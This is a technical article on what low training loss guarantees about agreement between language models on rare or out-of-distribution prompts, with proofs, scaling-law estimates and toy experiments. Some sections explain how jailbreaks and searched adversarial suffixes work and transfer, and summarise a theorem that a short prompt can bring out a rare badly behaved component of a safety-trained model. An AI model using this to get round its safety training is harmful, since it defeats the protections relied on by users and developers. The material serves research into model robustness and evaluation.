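# Language model behaviour on prompts outside the training distribution: what low loss guarantees and what attack transfer shows

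## Training loss and why two low-loss models must agree on ordinary text

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it so that its probabilities fit what actually comes next as closely as possible. Two models trained this way on similar writing tend to make similar predictions about ordinary sentences. It is much harder to say whether they also behave alike on input that looks nothing like ordinary writing, such as a string of nonsense or a prompt engineered to get past a safety rule. The answer affects how far a safety test on one model applies to another, and it bears on why an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another.

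For ordinary text there is a proof, and it is short. It starts from the number that training pushes down.

### Next-token prediction and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A prompt, the text a user types in, is also a prefix. To produce a reply, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats.

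The usual score for these predictions is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if the probability was one half, and 6.9 nats if it was one in a thousand.

No model can reduce its average loss to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. Suppose that after a certain prompt half of all writers put "tea" and half put "coffee". The best possible prediction is 50% for each, which gives an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that gives tea 60% and coffee 40% has an average loss of 0.714 nats. The extra 0.02 nats comes from the error in the model's probabilities.

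The same split works for any prompt. Write p(y|x) for the probability that token y follows prefix x in the training distribution, the idealised source from which the training text is a sample, and q(y|x) for the model's probability. The average loss on x is the sum of p·log(1/q) over all tokens y. Since 1/q equals 1/p times p/q, the logarithm breaks into two parts:

Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

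The first part is the entropy of the next token, and the model does not appear in it. The second is the KL divergence from the data to the model, a measure of how badly the model's distribution predicts samples from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Now average over prefixes, counting each as often as the training distribution produces it:

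loss = irreducible loss + average KL divergence from the data to the model

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from the same equation. The irreducible loss is the lowest average loss that any model could reach on that text. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that minimum.

Developers can measure a model's total loss on any text, but the measurement doesn't separate the irreducible part from the excess. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that working out how much of the loss on a word is excess requires asking humans what else might have come next. When two models are compared on the same text, the irreducible part cancels, so equal losses mean equal excess losses. Those excess losses could still be large, though, and the agreement proof needs them to be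 small.

### Estimating the irreducible loss

The standard approach is to train many models of increasing size, plot their losses and extrapolate the curve. A formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted trends that let the loss fall towards zero, but noted that these would eventually have to level off because natural language has non-zero entropy. Extrapolated far beyond any model of the time, their trend for computing power crossed a limit set by the slower growth in training data. They conjectured that the loss at this crossing point was a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

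Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit, the last two terms vanish, leaving E, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. They estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

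That gap of 0.12 nats comes from using the same formula on nearly the same data. It is small compared with a total loss of around 2, but very large compared with the excess loss of a good model.

Better optimisation will not settle the value of the floor, E, because nobody can observe it. E is the loss at infinite model size and infinite data, so every estimate of it is an extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula describes the models it was fitted to well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between those models and the test models widens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built a synthetic example with two fits, both within 1% of the best achievable fitting error. At 300 times the training range, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied for the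 same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei were studying forecasts, not the floor itself, but such fits trade off E against the other parameters, so there is little reason to think that estimates of E are free of this ambiguity.

Estimating the exponent accurately requires an accurate floor, but estimating the floor usually requires fitting the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six open research models from the Pythia family with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

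The choice of formula can affect the estimated loss floor even more than the fit does. On computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that the Hoffmann formula gave a substantial floor, while a rival formula, Farseer, gave one near zero. The agreement proof concerns the distribution the text was drawn from, which can be observed only through samples and in which the same prefix could have continued differently. The argument for a zero floor is instead about a finite collection of text, where almost every long prefix occurs exactly once and so leaves no uncertainty about the next token.

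There is also no single number for "the entropy of English". *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted loss limits for several open models and got 2.35 to 2.70 nats per token on the same web corpus, 2.20 on Wikipedia and 3.28 on poetry. Part of the spread on the web corpus comes from how each model splits text into tokens, since the model with the highest limit per token had the lowest per character. The most recent estimate, by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, avoids tokens and gives 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. At four or five bytes per token, the range spans about a third of a nat per token.

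### The agreement bound

Suppose two models have excess losses e₁ and e₂ on the same text distribution. If e₁ and e₂ are small, both models are close to the data, so they must be close to each other. KL divergence can't show this directly because it isn't a proper distance. It differs between the two directions, and the divergence between the models can exceed the sum of their divergences from the data. The proof therefore uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the tea-and-coffee example, the 60/40 model is at distance 0.1 from the data.

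1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts one measure into the other. At every single prefix, the total variation distance between data and model is at most √(KL/2).

2. The excess loss is an average over prefixes, so the inequality needs averaging too. Jensen's inequality covers this step: because the square root curve bends downwards, an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The average distance between the data and the first model is therefore at most √(e₁/2), and for the second model it is at most √(e₂/2).

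3. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so at each prefix the distance between the two models is at most the distance from the first model to the data plus the distance from the data to the second. Averaging gives the bound:

average total variation distance between the models ≤ √(e₁/2) + √(e₂/2)

The first two steps are standard in this literature. *Trace Reconstruction with Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses them on a quite different task to bound how far a trained model is from the best possible predictor.

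With e₁ = e₂ = 0.02 nats, each square root is √0.01 = 0.1, so the bound is 0.2. The two models therefore differ by at most 0.2, averaged over ordinary prefixes, in the probability they give to any set of next tokens.

No proof could give a much tighter bound for excess losses of this size. Suppose a second model gives tea 40% and coffee 60%. Both models then have an excess loss of 0.0204 nats on that prompt, and the distance between them is exactly 0.2. The example also shows that models with similar probabilities can produce different outputs. If both models always print their most probable token, one always prints "tea" and the other "coffee", although neither is far from the truth.

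A second qualification is that the bound covers only one token, while people mostly care about whole replies. KL divergences add up along a text, so over the next n tokens the excess loss is n times as large and the bound grows with √n. At an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 after 25 tokens, which is a sentence or two. From that point it guarantees no agreement, though two models may still write similar paragraphs.

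The bound also requires both excess losses to be measured on the same text. Two companies with different training sets have, strictly speaking, different training distributions, but both models can be scored on a third body of writing, and the bound then holds for that writing. The bound is always an average weighted by frequency, so a prompt that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text has little effect on it.

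### How close real models are to the floor

An excess loss of 0.02 is convenient for an example but optimistic for a real model. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its excess loss is about 0.16 nats per token under the formula as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, and about 0.23 with the original coefficients. For two models of that quality, the bound on the distance between their distributions is 0.56 with the refitted formula and 0.67 with the original, and the maximum possible distance is 1. Reducing the excess to 0.02, with the error split evenly between size and data, would take roughly 29 trillion parameters and 350 trillion tokens under the refitted formula. Such formulas extrapolate badly, so those two figures should not be taken literally. Chinchilla is also an old model, and newer training methods have presumably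 lowered the excess at any given size. Still, the guarantee is weaker in practice than "both models are nearly perfect" suggests.

Fortunately, disagreement on ordinary text is something one can simply measure, with no estimate of the floor at all. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues blend the predictions of two or more models by averaging their log probabilities. The blend always has a loss at least as low as the average of its members, and the gain equals the average KL divergence from the blend to the members. They call it the spread. Since the blend cannot get below the irreducible loss either, the spread can never exceed the members' average excess loss, which is a second agreement guarantee, this time in nats. (*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses a related midpoint argument to prove that independently trained models agree on average under squared loss.)

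In their comparisons of public models, the spread shrank slowly as the models grew. The fitted exponents were between 0.118 and 0.200, so models ten times larger have a spread 24% to 37% smaller. The rest of the excess loss, which is the error the models share, fell faster in all six fitted series at their central estimate of the floor. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining excess loss comes from errors they don't share.

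Disagreement can even grow while the loss falls. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Between roughly the 256th and the 2,000th training step, the models moved sharply apart while their losses kept falling. After that, the larger ones slowly came back together, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. This is consistent with the bound, which only sets a maximum on disagreement. That maximum falls with the loss, but while the excess loss is large, it is still high enough to let disagreement grow.

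### The claim that strong models converge

Fehlauer and colleagues note that language models that fitted the data-generating distribution perfectly would all be the same distribution. Some people think that models in practice are already close to this. In a post reproduced by Willison (2024), an OpenAI employee who had spent a year training generative models concluded that nearly every model trained on the same dataset for long enough "converges to the same point". On this view, the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and the architecture and optimiser are just ways of reaching that behaviour efficiently.

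Two models with low loss must agree on text that the dataset contains in some quantity, but the bound does not guarantee agreement on other text. We therefore can't assume that studying one strong model will show how others behave in general. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that models with near-zero KL divergence between them, and so with equivalent test loss, can still behave very differently.

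*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related but bolder claim about what happens inside models. It proposes that networks with different objectives, trained on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. (The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as the shadows and the networks recovering what casts them.) The paper compares networks' representations, which are the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same inputs near one another. Huh and colleagues found that the more capable of 78 vision models had more similar representations, and that language models which predict text better have representations more like those of vision models. They suggest that networks converge because fewer solutions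 work when a model has to do many tasks, bigger models are more likely to reach the best solution, and deep networks lean towards simple ones. They also write that, with enough data, training should end in "a very small solution set", which is very close to the loss argument.

Low loss constrains a network's outputs, but two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why their argument also needs the preference for simplicity. Ziyin and Chuang show that in a simplified kind of network, most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not share representations, but the usual training algorithm finds the ones that do. In that case, the convergence results from the training procedure and not from low loss alone.

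The evidence for the hypothesis is also weaker than its fame suggests. The alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong alignment with noise or weak alignment. Gröger and colleagues have since re-examined the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation.

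### Chat models, jailbreaks and transfer

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Few people use a model in that state. Developers train it further on sample conversations and on judgements about which replies are better, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them and refuses certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This second stage changes the model's probabilities, so the pretraining loss does not describe a chat model's refusals.

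A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are readable English, such as elaborate role play. Others append an adversarial suffix to the request, which is a short, usually nonsensical string found by automated search. Researchers score an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful test requests it gets the model to answer.

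An attack transfers when an input found or optimised on one model, the source, also succeeds on another, the target. Transfer is the main reason people suspect that models agree far outside ordinary text. A nonsense suffix is very unlike normal writing, and the bound gives no reason to expect two models to respond to it in the same way. When they do, something other than low loss on ordinary text must explain it.

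## How the guarantee weakens as prompts become rarer

The agreement bound applies to an average over the whole training distribution, but people who test or attack a model usually care about one kind of prompt, such as chemistry questions or requests that end in a string of nonsense. If that kind is rare, two models can both have low average loss and still respond to it very differently.

### From the average to one class of prompts

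Pick any class of contexts and call its share of the training distribution w. A model's excess loss e is then a weighted sum:

e = w × (average KL divergence within the class) + (1 − w) × (average KL divergence elsewhere)

KL divergence is never negative, so the second term is at least zero. That leaves

average KL divergence within the class ≤ e/w

A model reaches this limit if it predicts everything else perfectly and makes all its errors inside the class.

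The rest of the agreement proof works within the class exactly as it did for all text. For two models that both have excess loss e, it gives

average total variation distance within the class ≤ 2√(e/2w) = √(2e/w)

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more holds for any two models and guarantees nothing. The bound is 1 or more when w is at most 2e, which is 4% of contexts if the excess loss e is 0.02 nats.

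Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergences are large, so a vacuous bound doesn't quite mean that the models can disagree completely. The sharpest possible bound is √(1 − exp(−2e/w)), which comes from measuring the overlap between the two models directly instead of adding up their distances from the data. It stays below 1 for any positive w but approaches 1 as w shrinks. At 4% of contexts it is 0.80, and models can differ by that much in the tea-and-coffee example. If writers split evenly and one model gives tea 90% while the other gives it 10%, each has a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats from the data, and the distance between them is 0.8.

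For two models with an excess loss of 0.02 nats each, the limits are:

| Share of contexts, w | Limit on average KL divergence, e/w | Pinsker bound on distance | Sharpest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 nats | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 nats | 1 (vacuous) | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 200 nats | 20 (vacuous) | indistinguishable from 1 |
| 0 | none | none | none |

A limit of 200 nats is loose. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a KL divergence from the data of at most 10.4 nats, the natural logarithm of 32,000. A model could therefore guess at random on every context in a class and keep its overall excess loss within 0.02 nats, provided the class made up less than about 0.2% of the distribution.

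The thresholds are higher for real models. Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.16 nats per token under the refitted scaling law. For two models with that excess loss, the Pinsker bound does not limit how much their predictions can differ on any class that makes up less than about a third of all contexts.

These are worst cases, and a model's errors need not be concentrated in one class of prompts. Where a class has plenty of natural text, such as French legal writing, one can also score both models on that text alone. The full guarantee then applies to the class as its own distribution, using the excess losses measured on it. This is not possible for a nonsense prompt, because there is no body of writing that shows what normally follows it.

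### Prompts that never occur

At w = 0 the limit disappears. The data's prediction for the next token is the probability of the prefix followed by that token, divided by the probability of the prefix. If the prefix never occurs, this is zero divided by zero, so the agreement proof has no prediction from the data to compare each model with. Both models still make a prediction, because a neural network computes an output for any input.

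Models with the same loss can still behave differently, which is called non-identifiability. Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. A string that begins "aab" can be completed correctly, but one that begins "aba" can't, so "aba" has probability zero. Changing a model's response to "aba" therefore doesn't change its loss, even on unlimited data. A guarantee against non-identifiability requires every finite prefix to have non-zero probability.

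Most learning theory doesn't cover prompts that break a rule of the training language. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) points out that learning theory's standard tools mostly concern test data from the same source as the training data, and these prompts cannot come from that source.

### Prompts in the tail

Reizinger and colleagues consider it more realistic that a strange prompt has a tiny probability than that it has none. If every string has nonzero probability, a model whose excess loss is exactly zero must match the data on every prompt, so all such models agree with each other on every prompt.

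No real model has zero excess loss, though, and any positive excess means that agreement on rare prompts is no longer guaranteed. A wrong prediction raises the loss by its KL divergence multiplied by the share of contexts in which the model makes it. On a class that makes up one context in a million, an error of 10 nats adds only 0.00001 nats, far less than the 0.12-nat difference between the two estimates of the irreducible loss for the same Chinchilla data.

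Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They use an existing theoretical setting in which text comes from a mixture of simple random generators, each with its own hidden topic. In that setting, a model that matches the text distribution exactly will give the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples. They show that for any tolerance ε, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, another distribution within ε nats of the first gives a wrong answer. They call this ε-non-identifiability. Adding examples does not rule it out, because a longer string of examples is a less likely piece of text, so a wrong answer to it adds less to the average loss. The result is an existence proof, so it leaves open whether training would ever produce such a model.

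So far the loss has been an average over the true distribution, as if training data were unlimited. Training on a finite sample weakens the guarantee further. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, a source that produces a 1 with some small probability and otherwise a 0. If that probability is one in n and the training set has n examples, there is about a 37% chance that the set contains no 1. The model that fits the data best then gives 1 a probability of zero, even though 1 is in the source's support, so the model's KL divergence from the source is infinite.

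A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), a forum post about adversarial inputs, raised the same question. The commenter imagined playing a video game by pressing buttons at random for twenty minutes. The chance of getting past the first boss might be less than one in 10^100, so a million recorded games will almost certainly all be failures. A game that gets past the boss still belongs to the distribution of random games, but a model trained on the recordings has learned only from games that failed.

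Another participant argued more generally that theorems about fitted models work because the sample contains many points similar to the one being predicted, and those points pull the model towards the right answer. Far from the data there are no such points. Even if unusual cases technically make up an exponentially small part of the true distribution, their effect on the loss is also exponentially small, so an optimal loss is "exponentially weakly informative" about the model's behaviour on them.

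If a class of prompts has share w = exp(−n), the e/w limit on its KL divergence is e × exp(n), where e is the excess loss. To keep that limit constant as n grows, the excess loss would have to shrink as fast as the class's share. The participant acknowledged that overfitting and related effects complicate the argument, but its core is sound.

This argument concerns only what the loss can guarantee, and models often do well without a guarantee. A reply in the same thread gave the example of image generators, which produce good pictures of scenes that were certainly not in their training data. The first critic had already suggested that this might be because the architecture happens to generalise well, in which case the good results are due to the architecture rather than the loss.

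### Long documents

Even for ordinary prompts, the guarantee covers only a sentence or two of output, because the excess loss adds up over the text. An excess of 0.02 nats per token comes to 20 nats over a 1,000-token document, so the model typically gives the document a probability about 500 million times lower than the source does.

This arithmetic probably makes things look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task with answers of three different lengths, and the KL divergence over the whole answer grew in proportion to length. They also tracked how often the model gave a correct sample from the data a probability that was too low by some large factor. By the end of training, that share did not depend on length. Many small errors can therefore add up to a large divergence without any serious failure. Rare classes carry a different risk, because the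 average error over all prompts can be small even when the model is badly wrong about every prompt in the class.

### When prompts come from another distribution

A class of contexts is one example of a prompt distribution that differs from the training distribution. In general, write P(x) for how often training text produces context x, and Q(x) for how often x occurs among the prompts of interest. The average KL divergence over those prompts is

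Σ Q(x) KL(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × KL(x) ≤ R × e

where R is the largest value of the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). This ratio measures how over-represented a context is among the prompts compared with the training text. For a class with share w, it is 1/w inside the class and zero outside, which gives e/w again. If Q includes even one prompt that the training distribution never produces, R is infinite.

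For two models that each have excess loss e, the distance bound becomes √(2Re), where R is the most times as common any prompt is in use as in training. At an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, when R is 25, and beyond that it rules nothing out. If only a few prompts have extreme ratios, we can exclude them and still bound the average distance over the rest. For example, if 90% of prompts in use are at most five times as common there as in training, the average distance over that 90% is at most 0.47 at the same loss.

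Chen and colleagues make a similar argument when they relate pretraining to later tasks. If the training data contain a correct answer 10% of the time, an error rate of ε on the data can become 10ε on the task. They see little hope of good results on tasks that the training data barely cover. The main theorem of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns text that a model generates without a prompt, but an appendix cautions that out-of-distribution prompts can lead to significantly more hallucination, meaning invented facts.

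All of this assumes that Q was chosen without looking at the model, but a search for an adversarial suffix chooses strings by how the trained model responds. It tries one string after another and keeps whichever changes the response most. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing this, while a search that uses the model's internal calculations can look for that prompt directly. For such a search, Q puts all its weight on a single string, and R is one divided by the probability of that string.

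Selection of this kind is a problem even when the prompt itself is not unusual. Davis describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, using a million points from spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. The classifier made no errors on 10 million random samples, but the boundary it had learned was the wrong shape in most directions, so it misclassified some points on each sphere. Those points were as much a part of the training distribution as any others, but random sampling would almost never have found them.

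Testing a suffix found on one model against a second model avoids the selection problem, because nobody searched the second model for a weakness. But the suffix still almost never appears in ordinary text, so the density ratio remains enormous.

### How much of the space of prompts ordinary text covers

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens. Chinchilla's training text was 1.4 trillion tokens long, so it contained at most 1.4 trillion of them, or about one in every 10^78.

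Most ordinary 20-token strings are missing from the training text, but the agreement bound still covers them as a group, because it applies to fresh samples from the distribution and not just to the sentences in the training set. At an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats per token, 20 tokens carry about 36 nats of uncertainty, which corresponds to some 6 × 10^15 plausible strings, over 4,000 times as many as the training text could hold. The true number is higher, because 1.82 is an average over tokens that mostly have a long text before them, and tokens near the start of a text are harder to predict.

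Only about one in 10^74 possible strings is plausible, and nearly all the rest are nonsense. Together, the implausible strings have very little probability under the training distribution, so the bound is a poor guide to them, even to any that appeared in training.

Low loss leaves a model's behaviour on a prompt completely unconstrained only if the prompt has a probability of exactly zero. Nonsense prompts may not meet this condition, because scraped web pages contain keyboard mashing, broken character encodings, spam and random passwords. Training on them gives a model some practice at continuing gibberish, usually with more gibberish. Nor could anyone tell from a sample whether a given string has a probability of zero or of one in 10^60. Strict zero is an idealisation for web text, though it makes sense for a formal language, whose rules determine which strings are possible.

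A low average loss guarantees practically nothing about a model's behaviour on very rare prompts. If gibberish made up one context in 10,000, the average loss would have to be within two millionths of a nat of the irreducible loss to guarantee the same agreement on gibberish that an excess of 0.02 nats guarantees on ordinary text. Nonsense suffixes attached to clear requests in a chat differ from the gibberish on web pages and must be far rarer, so the guarantee for them is weaker still.

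### How a prompt can bring out a rare part of a model

The e/w limit shows that a model could behave strangely on rare prompts without much effect on its loss. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how a short prompt could bring such behaviour out. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

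P₊ is well behaved, P₋ is badly behaved, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has received any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

odds of the bad component after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more probable under the bad component than under the good one therefore shifts the model towards the bad one. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds by at least exp(β) on average. Under that assumption, they prove that there is always a prompt that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's level, and that it needs a length of only

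(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component much rarer makes the prompt only slightly longer. If α is one in 500 million, log 1/α is about 20. If β is 10 nats per sentence, two sentences are then enough to make the components equally likely, and the theorem guarantees a prompt of about 2.6 sentences for an ε of 0.01. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log n to the bracket.

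The theorem assumes that the model's distribution has components that stay distinguishable, with a fixed β. This is a real assumption, although treating the distribution as a mixture assumes very little, since any distribution can be written as one. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a model, so they used a version fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour as a stand-in for the bad component. For Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, they estimated that about three sentences would be needed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and it appeared at around that length. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times smaller for the model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

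Such a component barely changes the loss. Mixing a component of weight α into a model multiplies the probability of any document by at least 1 − α, so it raises the loss on the whole document by at most about α nats. In the example above, that is two billionths of a nat. Two models could therefore have practically the same loss but contain different components of this size, and a prompt that brought out the component in one might have no effect on the other. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the components reflect different sources in the training text. If so, models trained on the same text may well have similar components, but low loss does not require it.

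## Models with equal loss that behave differently on unseen prompts

Models may still agree on prompts where the agreement bound no longer applies. Proving that they can disagree requires two models with the same loss that respond differently to the same prompt. Researchers have trained such models on a toy language and constructed others mathematically.

### A rule that the loss does not test

Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on their toy language, which has two rules. Each string must have equally many a's and b's, and no a may come after a b. If a prompt already breaks the second rule, the model can't fix the order by adding more letters, but it can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal.

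*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, a follow-up by the same group, gives the example prompt bbaab. No string in the language starts with a b, so the prompt is out of support. It contains three b's and two a's, so a model that adds one a and stops ends up with three of each and follows the counting rule. A model that stops immediately, or adds another b and stops, breaks the rule.

If the three models make the same predictions everywhere else, their losses are exactly equal, because bbaab never occurs in the language.

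Reizinger and colleagues tested the models on all 256 eight-letter prompts. Only five can begin a valid string, so the other 251 are out of support. On those 251, ordinarily trained models followed the counting rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds.

To show that this result did not follow from the loss alone, they trained two more groups of models with extra examples, each pairing an out-of-support prompt with a completion. The completion made the letter counts equal in the helpful examples and left one letter too many in the poisoned ones. The extra training covered only the completions, so the models did not learn to produce the prompts.

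| Training | Loss on valid strings | Counting rule kept (mean) | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| With poisoned examples | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The helpful group's loss is about 7% below the ordinary group's. The ordinary and poisoned groups are more closely matched, with losses that differ by less than the typical variation between runs. Even so, one of these two groups kept the rule almost half the time and the other never did.

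How far 43.7% is above chance depends on the baseline. Reizinger and colleagues use zero, the score of untrained networks. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* uses 15.4%, the calculated score of a model that picks every token at random.

The follow-up also compared four kinds of network on this language. Their test losses were all between 0.019 and 0.022, but they followed the counting rule on between 30% and 66% of the out-of-support prompts. These percentages are the best scores reached, so they overstate how well all four typically did. The transformer scored highest, although its loss was slightly worse than the others'. All four networks followed the order rule, never putting an a after a b within their own completions, although low loss did not require this either.

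These percentages show how often each model keeps a rule, not how often two models agree. Two models that each score 44% might succeed on the same prompts or on quite different ones. But the best and worst of the 20 ordinary runs, which had the same architecture and training data, scored 29 percentage points apart, so those two models must have treated at least 29% of the prompts differently.

### A failure that costs almost nothing

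In the toy language, the strange prompts have a probability of exactly zero, which may never be true of prompts in real text. Reizinger and colleagues' result on ε-non-identifiability, which concerns in-context learning, covers prompts that are merely rare. The proof edits a good model in one place.

In this example, a distribution p learns in context, so after enough examples its most probable next token is the right answer. It gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the runner-up 20%. A second distribution, q, is identical to p except at the answer position in prompts of this exact form, with n examples followed by a question. There, q splits the same 90% differently, giving the runner-up 46% and the right answer 44%. If both models print their most probable token, only p gives the right answer.

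At that position, the KL divergence from p to q is 0.16 nats. Reizinger and colleagues show that an edit of this kind never costs more than log(2/(1 − δ)) nats, where δ is the runner-up's lead. With a lead of 0.02, the limit is 0.71 nats. Since q differs from p only on prompts of this form, the total is at most

KL(p‖q) ≤ log(2/(1 − δ)) × (probability that p produces text of this form)

Text has this form only if a separator, such as a line break, appears in the right place after every example. If the chance of that is at most c each time, with c below 1, the probability of n examples in a row is at most cⁿ. With c at one half, the divergence between the two distributions over the whole document is less than 0.0007 nats for ten examples and less than a millionth of a nat for 20. A long enough prompt brings the divergence below any ε > 0.

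A split of 44% against 46% is nearly a tie, which hardly shows that a model can't learn in context, but a severe failure would add little more to the total divergence. If q gave the right answer a probability of 1% and the runner-up 89%, the divergence at that position would be 2.7 nats. If every such prompt were like this one, two more examples would bring the total back under 0.0007 nats.

The proof builds a different q for each prompt length, but a single model could also fail on all long prompts, because the upper bounds on the loss added at each length form a geometric series. When c is one half, the bound for failing at every length from 11 examples upwards is the same as for failing at ten examples alone.

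The argument's weak point is the value of c. On the web, a page that has already shown ten quiz questions with answers will probably show an eleventh, so c is close to 1 for such pages. The theoretical setting avoids this problem by spreading probability over a continuum of topics, so that the one topic behind the prompt has no probability of its own. In real text, the probability of long lists presumably falls much more slowly than the proof assumes. It still falls, so the conclusion holds, but the prompts may have to be far longer than these numbers indicate.

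### Similar outputs from unrelated representations

Two models would respond alike even to a prompt outside the training data, where the loss does not constrain their replies, if both turned every prompt into the same internal features and computed their replies from those features in the same way. The question is whether low loss guarantees that two models share these features and computations.

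Under certain conditions, two language models whose outputs match exactly also have closely related internal representations. In its last layer, a language model represents the prompt x as a vector f(x), a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It also has a vector g(y) for each token y, called the token's unembedding. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose two models use vectors of the same length and give identical probabilities to every token after every prompt. If the vectors point in enough different directions, then by a known theorem a fixed linear transformation turns one model's prompt vectors into the other's, so the two models hold the same information in different coordinates.

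*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this conclusion fails when the two models' output distributions are extremely close but not identical. The proof rearranges the unembedding vectors. For example, suppose a vocabulary consists of six drinks, whose unembedding vectors have length ρ and are spaced evenly around a circle. Each prompt has a vector of length 1 that points towards the drink it calls for. One model has tea between coffee and milk, while the other orders the drinks differently and has tea between wine and juice. Each prompt vector moves with its drink, so it points towards the same drink in both models.

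After a prompt that calls for tea, both models give tea the same probability but differ in the probabilities they give other drinks. When ρ is 3, tea gets 68% and each of its two neighbours gets 15%. Coffee is next to tea in the first model and gets 15%, but in the second it is two places away and gets less than 1%. When ρ is 18, tea gets 99.98% in both models and every other drink gets almost nothing, so the KL divergence between the models is close to zero. Raising ρ lengthens the token vectors but leaves the prompt vectors unchanged, and no linear transformation turns one model's arrangement into the other's.

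In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats as ρ rose from 3 to 18. Their measure of representation similarity, mean canonical correlation, never rose above 0.001. It equals 1 when the two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other.

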